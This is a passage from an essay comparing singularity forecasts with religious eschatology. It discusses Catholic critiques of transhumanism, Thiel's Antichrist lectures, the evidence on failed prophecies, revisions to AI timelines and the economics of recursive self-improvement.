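The commission holds that the wish to go beyond one's present condition is part of human nature. It borrows Dante's verb for this, *transumanar*, to pass beyond the human, which he coined for what happens to a soul in paradise. The word reflects the old doctrine of deification, or *theosis*, that God gives people a share in his own life. Athanasius wrote in the fourth century that the Son of God became human "to make us God". Christianity therefore promises at least as much as Kurzweil, who thinks evolution moves towards God but never reaches him.

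The commission rejects the idea that people could deify themselves. It says that only God can deify them, and it calls deification "the exact opposite of transhumanist self-deification".

Leo XIV bases his argument on Thomas Aquinas's teaching that an infinite distance separates human nature from the life of God. No finite series of improvements can shorten an infinite distance. A mind a million times faster than Einstein's would be as far from God as Einstein was, so enhancement isn't even partial progress towards salvation. Teilhard, by contrast, expected evolution to lead towards union with Christ.

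Aquinas's premise also makes enhancement less threatening. If the distance between God and humans is infinite, someone who lives for a thousand years has taken nothing that belongs to God. A theologian who objects to enhancement therefore needs further reasons, such as its effects on the people who attempt it or on those around them.

### Four responses to a finite life

People know that they will die, yet they can imagine something without end. Drawing on the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, the International Theological Commission lists four ways to respond:

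- treat the finite as if it were everything
- escape into a made-up infinity
- come to terms with being finite
- live with the tension between finite and infinite, hoping for a fulfilment that comes as a gift

The commission recommends living with the tension, and regards both escaping the finite and worshipping it as forms of despair. Its case against people who come to terms with death is much weaker. It asserts that nobody can find fulfilment in a finite condition, but someone who has enjoyed her life and expects nothing after it seems to be a counterexample, and the commission doesn't explain why she is mistaken.

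It then distinguishes two movements that people often confuse, transhumanism and posthumanism. Transhumanists keep the human individual at the centre and want technology to let that individual live for ever. The commission finds this presumptuous, "both naive and arrogant". Posthumanists, in the commission's strict sense, doubt that there is any fixed human form worth preserving, and welcome hybrids of human and machine. The commission calls this escapism and thinks it starts from contempt for the human. Its examples of posthumanists are mostly academic philosophers such as Rosi Braidotti, who criticise the idea that humans are the measure of everything and seldom promise anyone immortality.

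Kurzweil, whom the commission cites, fits its account of transhumanism well. Moravec fits both descriptions, because he wanted to save individual minds and also expected machines to replace biological life. Bostrom's recent calculation is harder to place, because a life of about 1,400 years is long but finite, so it is not an escape into infinity. The commission admits that the definitions are still fluid.

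Leo XIV compares the two movements to islands in an archipelago, separate but surrounded by the same assumptions about technology and human limits. He accepts the use of technology but objects to the view of the human being that may come with it. He argues that people who see the human being as something to perfect or surpass will more easily regard some lives as less worthy and justify "necessary sacrifices" by the weakest.

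The history of eugenics shows that wanting to overcome human limits can lead to contempt for the weak, but it doesn't have to. Bostrom's case for speed, for example, is strongest for the old and the sick.

Leo's more distinctive claim is that people often flourish through their limits. Illness, failure and bereavement can teach compassion and open people to one another and to God. He adds that abolishing all suffering would also abolish love, since anyone who loves can lose what they love. He still says plainly that it is right to relieve suffering.

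### The argument from gift

Both texts rest on the idea that fulfilment is something people receive. Neither presents this as a formal argument, but it can be reconstructed in five steps:

1. Every life begins as a gift. Nobody produces themselves, and a child is already alive, and ideally already loved, before it can do anything to earn either.
2. People become fully themselves by receiving love and giving it, which nobody can do alone.
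3. Love has to be free, so nobody can manufacture it or force it from someone else.
4. What people ultimately want has no limit, so only God's love can satisfy them.
5. Technology can remove limits, but it can't produce a relationship that someone else must freely give. Removing limits therefore doesn't supply fulfilment.

Non-believers can accept most of the first three steps. Many healthy, rich people are lonely, and more health and money would not help them much. The fourth step requires faith, because a wish for something infinite is not evidence that anything infinite exists, just as Kurzweil's wish to have his father back is not evidence that a machine can return him.

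The conclusion is also modest, because removing limits could contribute a great deal to fulfilment even if it isn't enough on its own. Having enough food, for example, doesn't give people friends, but it leaves them more time for friendship than they would have if they were starving.

The International Theological Commission also argues that history can't reach its fulfilment without justice for its victims, including those who suffered in silence and left no trace. Abolishing ageing in 2045 would do nothing for a child murdered in 1945. Fedorov's plan to raise the dead was meant to address this problem, but Bostrom's calculation excludes the dead. His proposal might still be good policy, but it falls well short of what Christians mean by salvation.

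### A cure for ageing

Suppose a drug gave a woman of seventy the arteries, joints and memory of a woman of twenty-five, and kept them that way. She would avoid most heart disease, cancer and dementia. Neither text gives her doctor a reason to refuse to prescribe it. The commission welcomes early diagnosis and better public health, but it criticises the dream of escaping pain, ageing and death altogether.

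The drug would not fulfil that dream, since an accident or an illness unrelated to age could still kill her. She would also still face rejection, failure and the loss of people she loved, so she would have plenty of occasions to learn compassion. The drug would remove limits that often damage relationships. A man with advanced dementia may not recognise his daughter. If fulfilment comes through relationship, curing him serves it, and the argument from gift counts in favour of the drug.

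The commission's social objections are stronger. It fears a division between an enhanced class able to live indefinitely and everyone else, who would have no future. A high price for the drug could create that division for a time, but governments could reduce it by paying for the drug, as many do for vaccines.

The commission also worries that people would lose interest in having children, and the arithmetic supports its concern. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years, a stable population of 8.3 billion could have only about 6 million births a year, compared with roughly 130 million now. Unless the population grew or people settled elsewhere, most adults would spend centuries without a small child in the family. Theologians who see each birth as a gift, and the family as the place where people learn to receive such a gift, would consider this a serious loss.

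The boundary between medicine and enhancement is less clear. The commission defines enhancement as improvement beyond what is normal or average, and on how far it may go says only that people must balance what is technically possible against what is humanly sensible. Because ageing is normal, preventing it would count as enhancement under this definition. But for most of history it was also normal for parents to lose several of their children, and few people now regard vaccines as a rebellion against human nature.

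No experiment with a life-extending drug could test the deeper claim that people would remain unfulfilled. Theologians would say they had expected people to be restless at age 900, and if people were content instead, theologians could say they had settled for too little. Bernard Williams's worry that an endless life would become boring also applies to heaven, and the Christian answer is that God, unlike any list of activities, is inexhaustible.

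### A reply from Christian transhumanists

Some Christians think the Church draws the line in the wrong place. *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, a response to Leo's encyclical in a Christian transhumanist newsletter, accepts much of it. The response agrees that AI development is becoming reckless, compares the choice ahead to the one between nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and admits that some transhumanist positions contradict Church doctrine.

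The author disagrees with Leo about Christian humanism, which Leo offers as the alternative. The author calls it a Renaissance philosophy that may lack the intellectual tools for a digital age, and argues that Christian transhumanists should take what is sound from both humanism and secular transhumanism and use it, with the help of the Holy Spirit, to become "more than human".

The reply claims to have the missing tools but doesn't name them, which is a serious gap. It also ends very close to Leo's view, because it says that people become more than human by fulfilling their humanity in faith, hope and love. A commenter asked why the author didn't write "more fully human", since "more than human" suggests that God's creation was not enough. That objection would also apply to Pope Francis, whom Leo quotes as saying that people become fully human when they become more than human.

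The remaining dispute is whether God might use technology to give people what they hope for. Christians thank God for a successful operation without denying that a surgeon performed it, so a gift from God can come through human work. Leo writes that innovation can be a way of taking part in God's creation. But he and the commission would not extend this to salvation. Surgery restores a finite body, and on Aquinas's reasoning no amount of surgery brings anyone nearer to the life of God. A Christian transhumanist who accepts that reasoning can still want longer lives, but only for the same reasons as anyone else.

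### The Rapture and the singularity

The Catholic texts contain no dates or timetable. Many American evangelicals have both, and in this respect are closer to Kurzweil than to the pope. In *The Singularity and the Rapture*, the theologian Cole-Turner (2012) compared Kurzweil with the popular writers Hal Lindsey, Rick Warren and Rob Bell, whose combined sales he thought might exceed 100 million copies.

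Lindsey is the closest match. In *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), written with Carole Carlson, he suggested that the events of the end times could all happen within about forty years of Israel's founding in 1948. The Rapture would come first, followed by seven years of tribulation, Christ's thousand-year reign, a last revolt, and a new universe made from the atoms of the old one.

| Question | Lindsey | Kurzweil |
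|---|---|---|
| When will it happen? | Within a generation | Within a generation |
| Can people know the stages in advance? | Yes, from the Bible | Yes, from trends in technology |
| What changes in the end? | The whole universe | The whole universe |
| What causes it? | God, who was there from the beginning | A godlike intelligence that appears along the way |
| What do people contribute? | Almost nothing, beyond accepting Jesus | The technology that starts it |
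| What does technology do? | Mostly makes matters worse | Makes everything else possible |

Cole-Turner warns against exaggerating the difference in the human role, because in Kurzweil's story people build the first machines but a superhuman intelligence soon takes over. He also sees a resemblance to the Rapture in a scenario that Kurzweil borrows from John Smart, in which advanced civilisations create a new universe and leave this one.

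The other two evangelicals resemble Kurzweil less. Warren considers speculation about the date of Christ's return futile, and he tells readers they will never become gods. He calls each of them "a work in progress", almost the same phrase Bostrom uses for human nature, but he means that God is improving their character. Bell expects God to renew this world with people as partners, and Cole-Turner compares Bell's confidence that "love wins" to Kurzweil's trust that the growth of intelligence is good.

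Cole-Turner chose evangelical authors whose books sold well, so his comparison isn't evidence that Christianity as such resembles singularity belief. Lindsey and Kurzweil agree mainly about timing, on which Lindsey differs from Warren and from Catholic teaching. Lindsey's forty-year period ended in 1988. Cole-Turner notes that the first Christians expected the dead to rise within a few decades, and that later generations kept the faith and revised the timing.

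### Thiel's Antichrist

In September 2025 the investor Peter Thiel gave four lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the enemy many Christians expect to rule the world shortly before Christ returns. The lectures were off the record, but *The Washington Post* and *The Guardian* reported on recordings of them. According to The Week's *Religion* (2025), a digest of the coverage, Thiel called critics of technology and AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist". He said a modern Antichrist would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

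Peter Thiel's argument starts from Paul's warning in 1 Thessalonians that destruction will come suddenly, when people are talking of "peace and safety". Relevant's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist* (2026) reports that he takes these words to be the Antichrist's slogan. He argues that people frightened of AI, climate change or nuclear war would accept a world government that promised to protect them, and that this government would then halt science.

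Another of Paul's letters mentions an unnamed power that holds the Antichrist back. Theologians call this power the *katechon*, Greek for "restrainer". The UnPopulist's hostile essay *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror* reports that Thiel gives this role to the United States. He concedes that a country strong enough to restrain the Antichrist might also be strong enough to become the Antichrist.

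People can fear a permanent world tyranny without theological reasons. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about a regime that uses AI to make itself impossible to remove. But Thiel's conclusion also requires that limits on AI would lead to such a regime and that unlimited AI would not. The second claim is doubtful, since a government with powerful AI could watch its subjects more closely than any before it. Thiel himself has admitted that AI might kill everyone.

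Several clergy rejected the lectures. Kevin Deal, an Episcopal priest quoted by The Week, called Thiel's warnings heretical because the Antichrist in the Bible is a foil to Christ, not a means of spreading fear. When Thiel repeated the series in Rome in March 2026, an adviser to the pope on AI reportedly called it a "prolonged act of heresy", the phrase that gives Dagens' *Prolonged act of heresy* its title. In The Advocate's *'Agent of chaos' Peter Thiel is lecturing on the Antichrist*, the Jesuit James Martin advises people to ignore predictions about the end, because Jesus said that even he did not know when it would come. That argument also counts against Lindsey's forty-year prediction.

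Other critics think Thiel misreads his sources. In Paris in January 2026, he praised the French spelling *Antéchrist* because *ante* means "before" and the figure comes before Christ's return. The historian Schnapp, in *Peter Thiel et le fascisme de la fin des temps*, points out that Isidore of Seville rejected this derivation in the seventh century, explaining that the name means "against Christ". David Gibson, who directs a centre on religion and culture at Fordham University, sees a fairly ordinary American evangelical view of the end times in the lectures. According to *Relevant*, he also thinks Thiel mistakes Pope Benedict XVI's reflections on the future of the Church for a countdown.

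Thiel returned to Benedict in a July 2026 essay for the religious journal *First Things*, written with his colleague Sam Wolfe. They claimed that Benedict believed he was living in the end times. *Peter Thiel Accuses Benedict XVI's Longtime Friend of Being the Antichrist*, an article in the partisan Catholic newsletter Letters from Leo, objects that Thiel and Wolfe rely on what Benedict did not say, so that any silence confirms their theory. That is a fair criticism of their method, though they also cite a 2015 letter in which Benedict wrote that the power of the Antichrist was expanding.

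In Blaze Media's *A tech-fueled Antichrist would be bad. Obsessing over the Antichrist is worse*, a conservative columnist makes the simplest objection, which is that someone who wanted to replace Christ would want the most powerful tools available, so it is hard to see why he would stop their development. The Book of Revelation supports this objection, since the beast's ally wins followers by calling down fire from heaven and making a statue speak.

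Thiel also puts the choice too starkly. He told his San Francisco audience that choosing whether to have one world government was the same as choosing between "Antichrist or Armageddon". Leo XIV, whom Thiel has reportedly called Beijing's "useful idiot" over AI regulation, proposes a middle course. He wants international institutions strong enough to protect the common good, but he also defends subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that higher authorities should not take over what families, communities and other smaller bodies can do themselves. He applies that principle to technology companies as well as states, because a few companies now set many of the conditions of everyday life. Whether such institutions could restrain AI without becoming the tyranny Thiel fears is a political question that can't be settled from Paul's letters.

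## Whether resemblance to religion counts against the forecast

Like Lindsey, the American radio preacher Harold Camping expected the Rapture by a certain date, in his case 21 May 2011. The day before, a columnist used the prediction to criticize transhumanists. In First Things' *The Rapture and the Singularity Have Much in Common* (2011), he asked whether the singularity was "merely a materialist version of the Rapture". He wrote that both were due at a specific moment and that people believed in both on faith. Camping's prediction failed, as did his revised prediction that the world would end in October.

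### The argument from failed prophecies

People have predicted the end of the present world for more than two thousand years, and every predicted date so far has passed without it. The argument goes that they kept predicting it because they wanted it to be true. They hoped the end would bring justice, reunion with the dead and the distinction of living at the most important moment in history. Such wishes don't depend on what will happen, so the predictions they produce come true only by luck. Singularity forecasts have the same elements, as Geraci found in Moravec and Kurzweil, and the same appeal. They probably have the same cause, so they will probably fail too.

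The resemblance to religion is a substantive objection, since a forecast that promises what people have always wanted may exist only because they want it.

The premise that forecasters predict what they wish for fits some of them better than others. Kurzweil hopes for the future he predicts, but Yudkowsky now expects everyone to die, an outcome he dreads and that a wish to live forever can't explain. A critic can reply that predicting doom is flattering too, because it lets people see themselves as the few who saw it coming. That may be true of some forecasters, but a critic who accepts both hope and dread as motives could find one behind almost any forecast.

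The record of failed predictions is also less informative about extinction than about the Rapture, because nobody would be left to record a prediction of extinction that came true. This problem doesn't affect predictions of paradise, since people would still be there to record that they came true.

Bringsjord (2011) reached a harsher verdict, that belief in the singularity might be acceptable as religion but not as science. He thought that the abstract arguments for it failed and that observation counted against it, since any sharp toddler was far better at conversation than any machine. That was fair in 2011, but machines now hold conversations that no toddler could follow. Anyone who took the toddlers' lead as evidence against the forecast should accept that its loss is evidence in favour. Fluent machines don't prove that an intelligence explosion will follow, but observations can evidently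 support the forecast as well as count against it.

### Where a belief comes from

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its origin instead of by the evidence for it. When Charles Stross wrote a blog post tracing singularity ideas to Fedorov, readers in the LessWrong thread *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture* raised this objection. They suspected "guilt-by-association" and asked whether all geometers must be vegetarians because Pythagoras was one.

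Good ideas can have strange origins. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure when he dozed off and saw a snake seize its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because it explains how benzene behaves.

But the origin of a belief can matter. If someone believes in the singularity only because he wants to, his belief gives other people no evidence either way, just as a stopped clock gives no evidence of the time. Kurzweil's longing for his father therefore matters a great deal to readers who take his word for the forecast, but much less to those who can check the trends he relies on.

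*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), a study of past forecasts, suggests a way to judge a non-expert's prediction separately from the person who made it. The reader imagines that the prediction came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, or from the Unabomber. If it then seems more or less convincing, the reader was judging the author.

Another LessWrong thread, *The Singularity as Religion (yes/no links)*, collects essays on both sides, including one called "Rapture of the Nerds, Not". The participant who started it thought arguing over the boundaries of a word as vague as "religion" was a waste of time, and that the proper question was whether the singularity hypothesis was plausible and what would follow from it.

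One critic in the thread listed ten ways in which transhumanism resembled an Abrahamic religion, including an elect, a scripture and resurrection through cryonics. Another participant offered to accept the list for the sake of argument and asked what followed from it. The critic answered that public schools should then not teach transhumanism, and that its followers should stop thinking themselves more rational than believers. Both conclusions may be sensible, but neither bears on whether engineers can build a superintelligence.

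A third participant asked whether organisations devoted to the singularity were likely to pick up other habits of religious organisations. He thought the danger was small. But if such a group did drive out doubters, agreement among those who remained would be weak evidence for its forecasts.

### The choice of past cases

A reference class is the set of past cases people use to judge how likely a new forecast is to come true. Critics compare the singularity with failed prophecies, while people who hold the transition view compare it with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. A participant in the thread on religion called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". Both sides picked their cases by how they turned out. The failed prophecies all failed by definition, and the revolutions in the history books all happened, so neither set can show how often forecasts of enormous change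 come true.

A fairer reference class would include every published forecast of a radical technology, both those that came true, such as aeroplanes and atomic bombs, and those that have not, such as household fusion reactors and holidays on the moon.

Some forecasts that resemble religion turn out to be partly right and partly wrong. In 1909 the chemist Frederick Soddy wrote that people who could release the energy inside atoms might make the whole world "one smiling Garden of Eden". He was right that atoms held enormous energy and that people might learn to use it. Within forty years they had built reactors and bombs, but the paradise he described did not follow. A critic in 1909 who noticed the biblical language would have had good reason to doubt that paradise, but would have been wrong to dismiss the claim about atomic energy as well. Similarly, the resemblance of singularity forecasts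 to religion counts more heavily against the claim that machines will end death and want than against the claim that someone will build very capable machines.

Sober language is no guarantee either. The doomsday equation of 1960 used census figures and a plausible mechanism, and it failed within decades.

The comparison with earlier revolutions has its own hidden assumptions. Armstrong and Sotala propose testing such a model by asking whether it would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. If the industrial revolution needed Protestantism, and Protestantism happened only because of Martin Luther, then the revolution could easily have come much later or not at all, and Hanson's regular sequence of growth modes would be a coincidence. Anyone who relies on the sequence must therefore reject one of those two premises. Armstrong had run the test at length and concluded that Hanson's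 model contradicted many plausible beliefs about technology and society. Moore's law did better because it seemed to need only a market economy and the absence of great catastrophes.

Since either side can choose a reference class that suits it, the forecast has to be judged mainly on its causal argument, and a critic must find the step that fails. Armstrong and Sotala show how by distinguishing "grind" from "insight". Grind is progress that comes from steady work and money, and project managers predict it fairly well. Insight is a new idea, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will have one. Many forecasters predict that machines will match people once computers match the brain's processing power. This assumes that AI needs only grind, so the forecast fails if AI also needs insights that nobody has had yet. Finding a gap like this weakens the forecast more than finding another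 parallel with religion.

### A worked example

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a rough idea of how much a forecast's resemblance to religion should count against it. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 forecasts of enormous change will come true, and that 40 per cent of the true forecasts and 80 per cent of the false ones resemble religious prophecy. Suppose also that direct evidence, such as a successful test of the proposed mechanism, is found for half of the true forecasts and 5 per cent of the false ones.

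| Forecasts | Will come true | Will fail | Chance of coming true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Those that resemble prophecy | 80 | 640 | 11% |
| Those that also have direct evidence | 40 | 32 | 56% |

The same calculation is quicker in odds. A 20 per cent chance that the forecast is true means odds of 1 to 4. If a resemblance to religion is twice as likely in a false forecast as in a true one, the odds fall to 1 to 8. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the forecast is true then raises them to 10 to 8.

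The resemblance to religion is weak evidence against the forecast. It nearly halves the forecast's probability, but fairly good direct evidence more than offsets this.

A critic could object that resemblance to religion is far more than twice as common among false forecasts as among true ones. If it were fifty times as common, the forecast would have about a 5 per cent chance of being true, given the same direct evidence. But then at most one true forecast in fifty could sound religious. Soddy's example suggests that people often use religious language about real inventions, because they have few other words for such large changes.

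The method is also easy to misuse. Someone who arrives at the 20 per cent by thinking about failed prophecies has already accounted for the resemblance and would count it twice by adjusting for it again. If the direct evidence comes from enthusiasts who assess their own work, its factor should be less than ten.

### Dates and lifetimes

If wishes drive AI forecasts, forecasters should tend to place the event just early enough to save themselves. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* proposed this pattern as the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. The computer scientist Pattie Maes had collected public predictions of mind uploading and found that each person expected it around the time they turned seventy.

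Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on predictions of human-level AI. Two researchers had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year. For 55 of the predictions, he and Sotala could estimate when the predictor would die, and 12 of the 55 (22 per cent) put AI within five years of that person's estimated death. Sotala also did a simpler count that assumed everyone would live to 80. In 31 of 65 cases, the predictor could expect to live to see AI.

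AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a similar result from a later version of the data. The correlation between a predictor's age and how many years they expected to wait for AI was −0.017, which is practically zero. If people were predicting that AI would arrive in time to save their own lives, older predictors should expect it much sooner than younger ones.

This evidence is a better defense of forecasts of human-level AI than of the hope of salvation. Human-level AI would not in itself save anyone from death, but uploading might, so AI Impacts suggests that the Maes-Garreau law may still hold for predictions of uploading and the singularity. Nobody can check Maes's result because nobody kept the data. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, so a singularity in that year would save him only if medicine keeps him alive until then, as he expects.

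Armstrong and Sotala did find that people tended to put AI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they made the prediction. The fifteen predictions that had already failed had much the same spread of waiting times as the rest. A date twenty years off is near enough to make a researcher's work seem important and far enough away to spare him embarrassment during his career. These incentives are not specific to religion, since grant applicants have them as well as preachers.

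The best-known conclusion of the study, that experts predict no better than amateurs, was a mistake. In Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Katja Grace explains that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used one that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. Both men accepted the correction, and Armstrong supplied new figures:

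| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The samples are very small, as Armstrong warned. Still, the people who had committed their careers to general AI expected it soonest. They may have wanted to believe in it, or they may have chosen the field because they already believed in it.

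### What believers do when a date passes

For decades, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) led readers to think they knew how believers react to a failed prophecy. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter wrote it after joining a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials wrote messages through her hand. The messages foretold a great flood on 21 December 1954 and promised that flying saucers would rescue the faithful the day before.

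No saucers came, and early on the 21st Martin received a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Festinger and his colleagues reported that believers who had shunned publicity now sought it eagerly. They explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Believers who had given up too much to admit a mistake reassured themselves by converting others.

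In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), the independent scholar Thomas Kelly compared the book with newly unsealed files from Festinger's papers. He argues that its central claims are false and that the psychologists knew it. The group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor who believed in Martin, had sent an announcement to more than fifty editors and publishers. The book says that apparently none of them printed it, but Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*.

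He also found that the psychologists described similar events differently. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, but the book describes this period as one when the group hardly recruited. On 18 December, after the saucers first failed to arrive, she spent an hour and a half with an air force sergeant, and the book presents this as an example of energetic recruiting.

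The researchers had also influenced the group. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation, walked out, and told Laughead that he was losing his faith. Laughead replied that he himself had given up everything for the cause and could not let himself doubt. Riecken went back in, looking ecstatic, and said his doubts were gone. Martin then wrote the message that resolved the crisis. By Kelly's account, she recanted soon afterwards, and the group broke up.

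Kelly may overstate his case. A self-described non-expert in the forum thread *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* suspected him of exaggerating the difference between the book and the facts. Laughead's speech closely matches what cognitive dissonance theory would predict, though he made it to comfort a man who was pretending to doubt. Psychologists have also tested the theory in many laboratory experiments, so it doesn't depend on Martin's group.

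However, studies of other groups support Kelly on the main point. Pentecostals who had expected an apocalypse did not turn to recruiting when it failed to arrive. A Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm after a similar disappointment. Jehovah's Witnesses, who have survived several failed dates, recruited less after them. Kelly suggests that scholars overestimate how often such movements survive because the ones that collapse leave less to study.

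He found that disappointed followers of prophets often give up or change their minds. Critics therefore can't assume that singularity believers carry on after missed dates, and defenders can't cite those who quit or changed their minds as proof that the movement isn't religious. A better test of whether it is religious is what people do before the date arrives.

### Forecasts under revision

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI passes human abilities by the end of 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. They knew vague claims are more likely to come true, but thought specific ones were worth making even if a particular one was unlikely.

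When work on *AI 2027* began, its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought the event as likely as not. He had moved his median later by the time the scenario came out. Astral Codex Ten's announcement, *Introducing AI 2027*, has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The title *AI 2027* is easy to read as a firm prediction, and in January 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published a post correcting common misunderstandings about its dates.

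Kokotajlo already had a record that others could check, because in 2021 he had described what he expected from AI over the next five years. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, he got most of it right. He expected American limits on chip exports in mid-2024 and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. The rise in AI propaganda that he predicted did not happen. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, so he is a friendly judge, but he does list these misses.

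In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on quantitative measures was roughly 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted for 2025. At that pace, the changes that the scenario spreads over the 33 months to the end of 2027 would take about 51 months, until the middle of 2029.

In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project also admitted that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up work in early 2025, because the research organisation METR had not yet published its study, which found that programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. But one of the graders noted in a discussion on the newsletter Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario.

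Forecasters who grade their own predictions may be generous, and the result depends on which measures they choose and how they average them. But these predictions were specific enough for outsiders to grade too.

The group moved its dates later during 2025, and in April 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved them earlier again. The second change better distinguishes the forecast from prophecy, because a prophet who revises only when his date has passed can only postpone it. To move a date earlier, someone has to be watching the evidence while the date is still ahead. Alarm can also lead people to choose earlier dates, so it helps that the group publishes its model and its reasons.

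Larger groups have revised their dates too. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the median predicted date for the first general AI system was about 2031 at the end of 2024. By late July 2026, it was October 2032.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more cautious forecasts from a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If it did arrive by then, the experts' median year was 2050, while the median for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, was 2047. Part of the gap with Metaculus comes from the institute's demanding definition, under which AI must outdo nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical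 occupation. The institute also thinks recent results suggest that the median expert is underestimating progress. Even so, people who leave a 20 per cent chance that the event won't happen this century do not regard it as inevitable.

Forecasts by individual enthusiasts vary more. Elon Musk wrote in 2024 that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human the following year, and the post *2025 in AI predictions* rates this as mostly false. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that general AI would exist by the end of 2025. He was also wrong, but he had specified exactly how to test his claim, by whether a program could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. Another forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that a model would solve one of mathematics' million-dollar Millennium problems that year. None did, though 60 per cent forecasts should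 fail four times in ten.

Short-term results can also show who is more likely to be right about the long term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that people who expected human-level machines before 2030 also tended to expect faster gains on tests of AI. If gains keep falling short of their predictions, these forecasters will have reason, long before 2030, to push back their dates. Forecasters overall overestimated progress in 2025, though the paper suggests they need not change their views much.

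### The conduct of a prophet

Someone who keeps postponing an event without becoming less certain of it, like the invented consultant with his forecast about office work, is behaving like a prophet. One missed date is weak evidence of this, so the pattern usually takes several years to see.

Prophets can also keep the date of a failed prediction and change the event. After Christ failed to return in October 1844, some followers of the American preacher William Miller decided that the date was right but that Christ had instead begun a new task in heaven, a claim nobody could check. An AI company would be doing the same if it promised general intelligence by a certain year and then redefined the term to fit whatever it had built.

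A third sign is the belief that faith brings the event closer. The thread on religion describes a Facebook group that wanted the singularity by 2045 at the latest. The group asked its members to send "singularity messages" to friends or strangers at 20:45 on the first day of every month, because it believed greater awareness would make the singularity come sooner. One participant in the thread doubted that anybody did this. The idea isn't absurd, since publicity can bring in money and engineers, but choosing a time that matches the year makes the practice seem more like a ritual than recruitment.

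*AI 2027* has so far met these standards for forecasting. But it is easier to move a date than to give up the expectation behind it, and someone who thinks that superintelligence will come eventually can accept any number of delays. A harder test is whether she can say in advance what would persuade her that it isn't coming this century. One possible answer is ten years in which AI systems hardly improve, even though companies keep spending more on chips and research.

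## Whether the change would be sudden and final

Ten years of stagnation might be evidence against superintelligence, but AI did not stagnate in 2026. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that industry leaders said in August that AI had reached the singularity, which Axios defined as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution.

That definition requires much less than Vinge's. A machine can speed up work on its successor without the successor speeding up progress any further, and a fast change need not be permanent. Anyone who expects a sudden change has to show that each generation of machines would speed up progress more than the last, and anyone who expects it to be final has to explain why nobody could undo it later.

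### What a self-sustaining loop requires

I. J. Good thought that once a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, nine economists (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) disagree, because research may get harder as people use up the easy ideas. Better AI speeds up research, but each further improvement also takes more research. Self-improvement sustains itself only if each gain in AI speeds up research by more than the difficulty of the next gain increases.

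Suppose every doubling in the ability of AI systems makes research twice as fast, and the first doubling takes twelve months. The time each later doubling takes then depends on how much more work it requires than the one before.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the first four doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months | Acceleration |
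| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12 and 12 months | Steady exponential growth |
| Three times as much | 12, 18, 27 and 40.5 months | Slowdown |

AI helps the researchers equally in all three cases. In the first, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, as they did in the doomsday equation. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can't become infinite on a fixed date unless the time each round of the loop takes falls rapidly towards zero. Developers have to train and test each new system, and if that always takes at least a month, growth stays finite. It could still be faster than exponential, so the change could be very abrupt.

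Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as a product of three numbers:

(return to research) × (response of research to AI) × (response of AI to better algorithms) > 1

Each number is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. The first is estimated at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources spent on improving them had both been tripling every year. The third is estimated at about 6.5, on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI. The second must then exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

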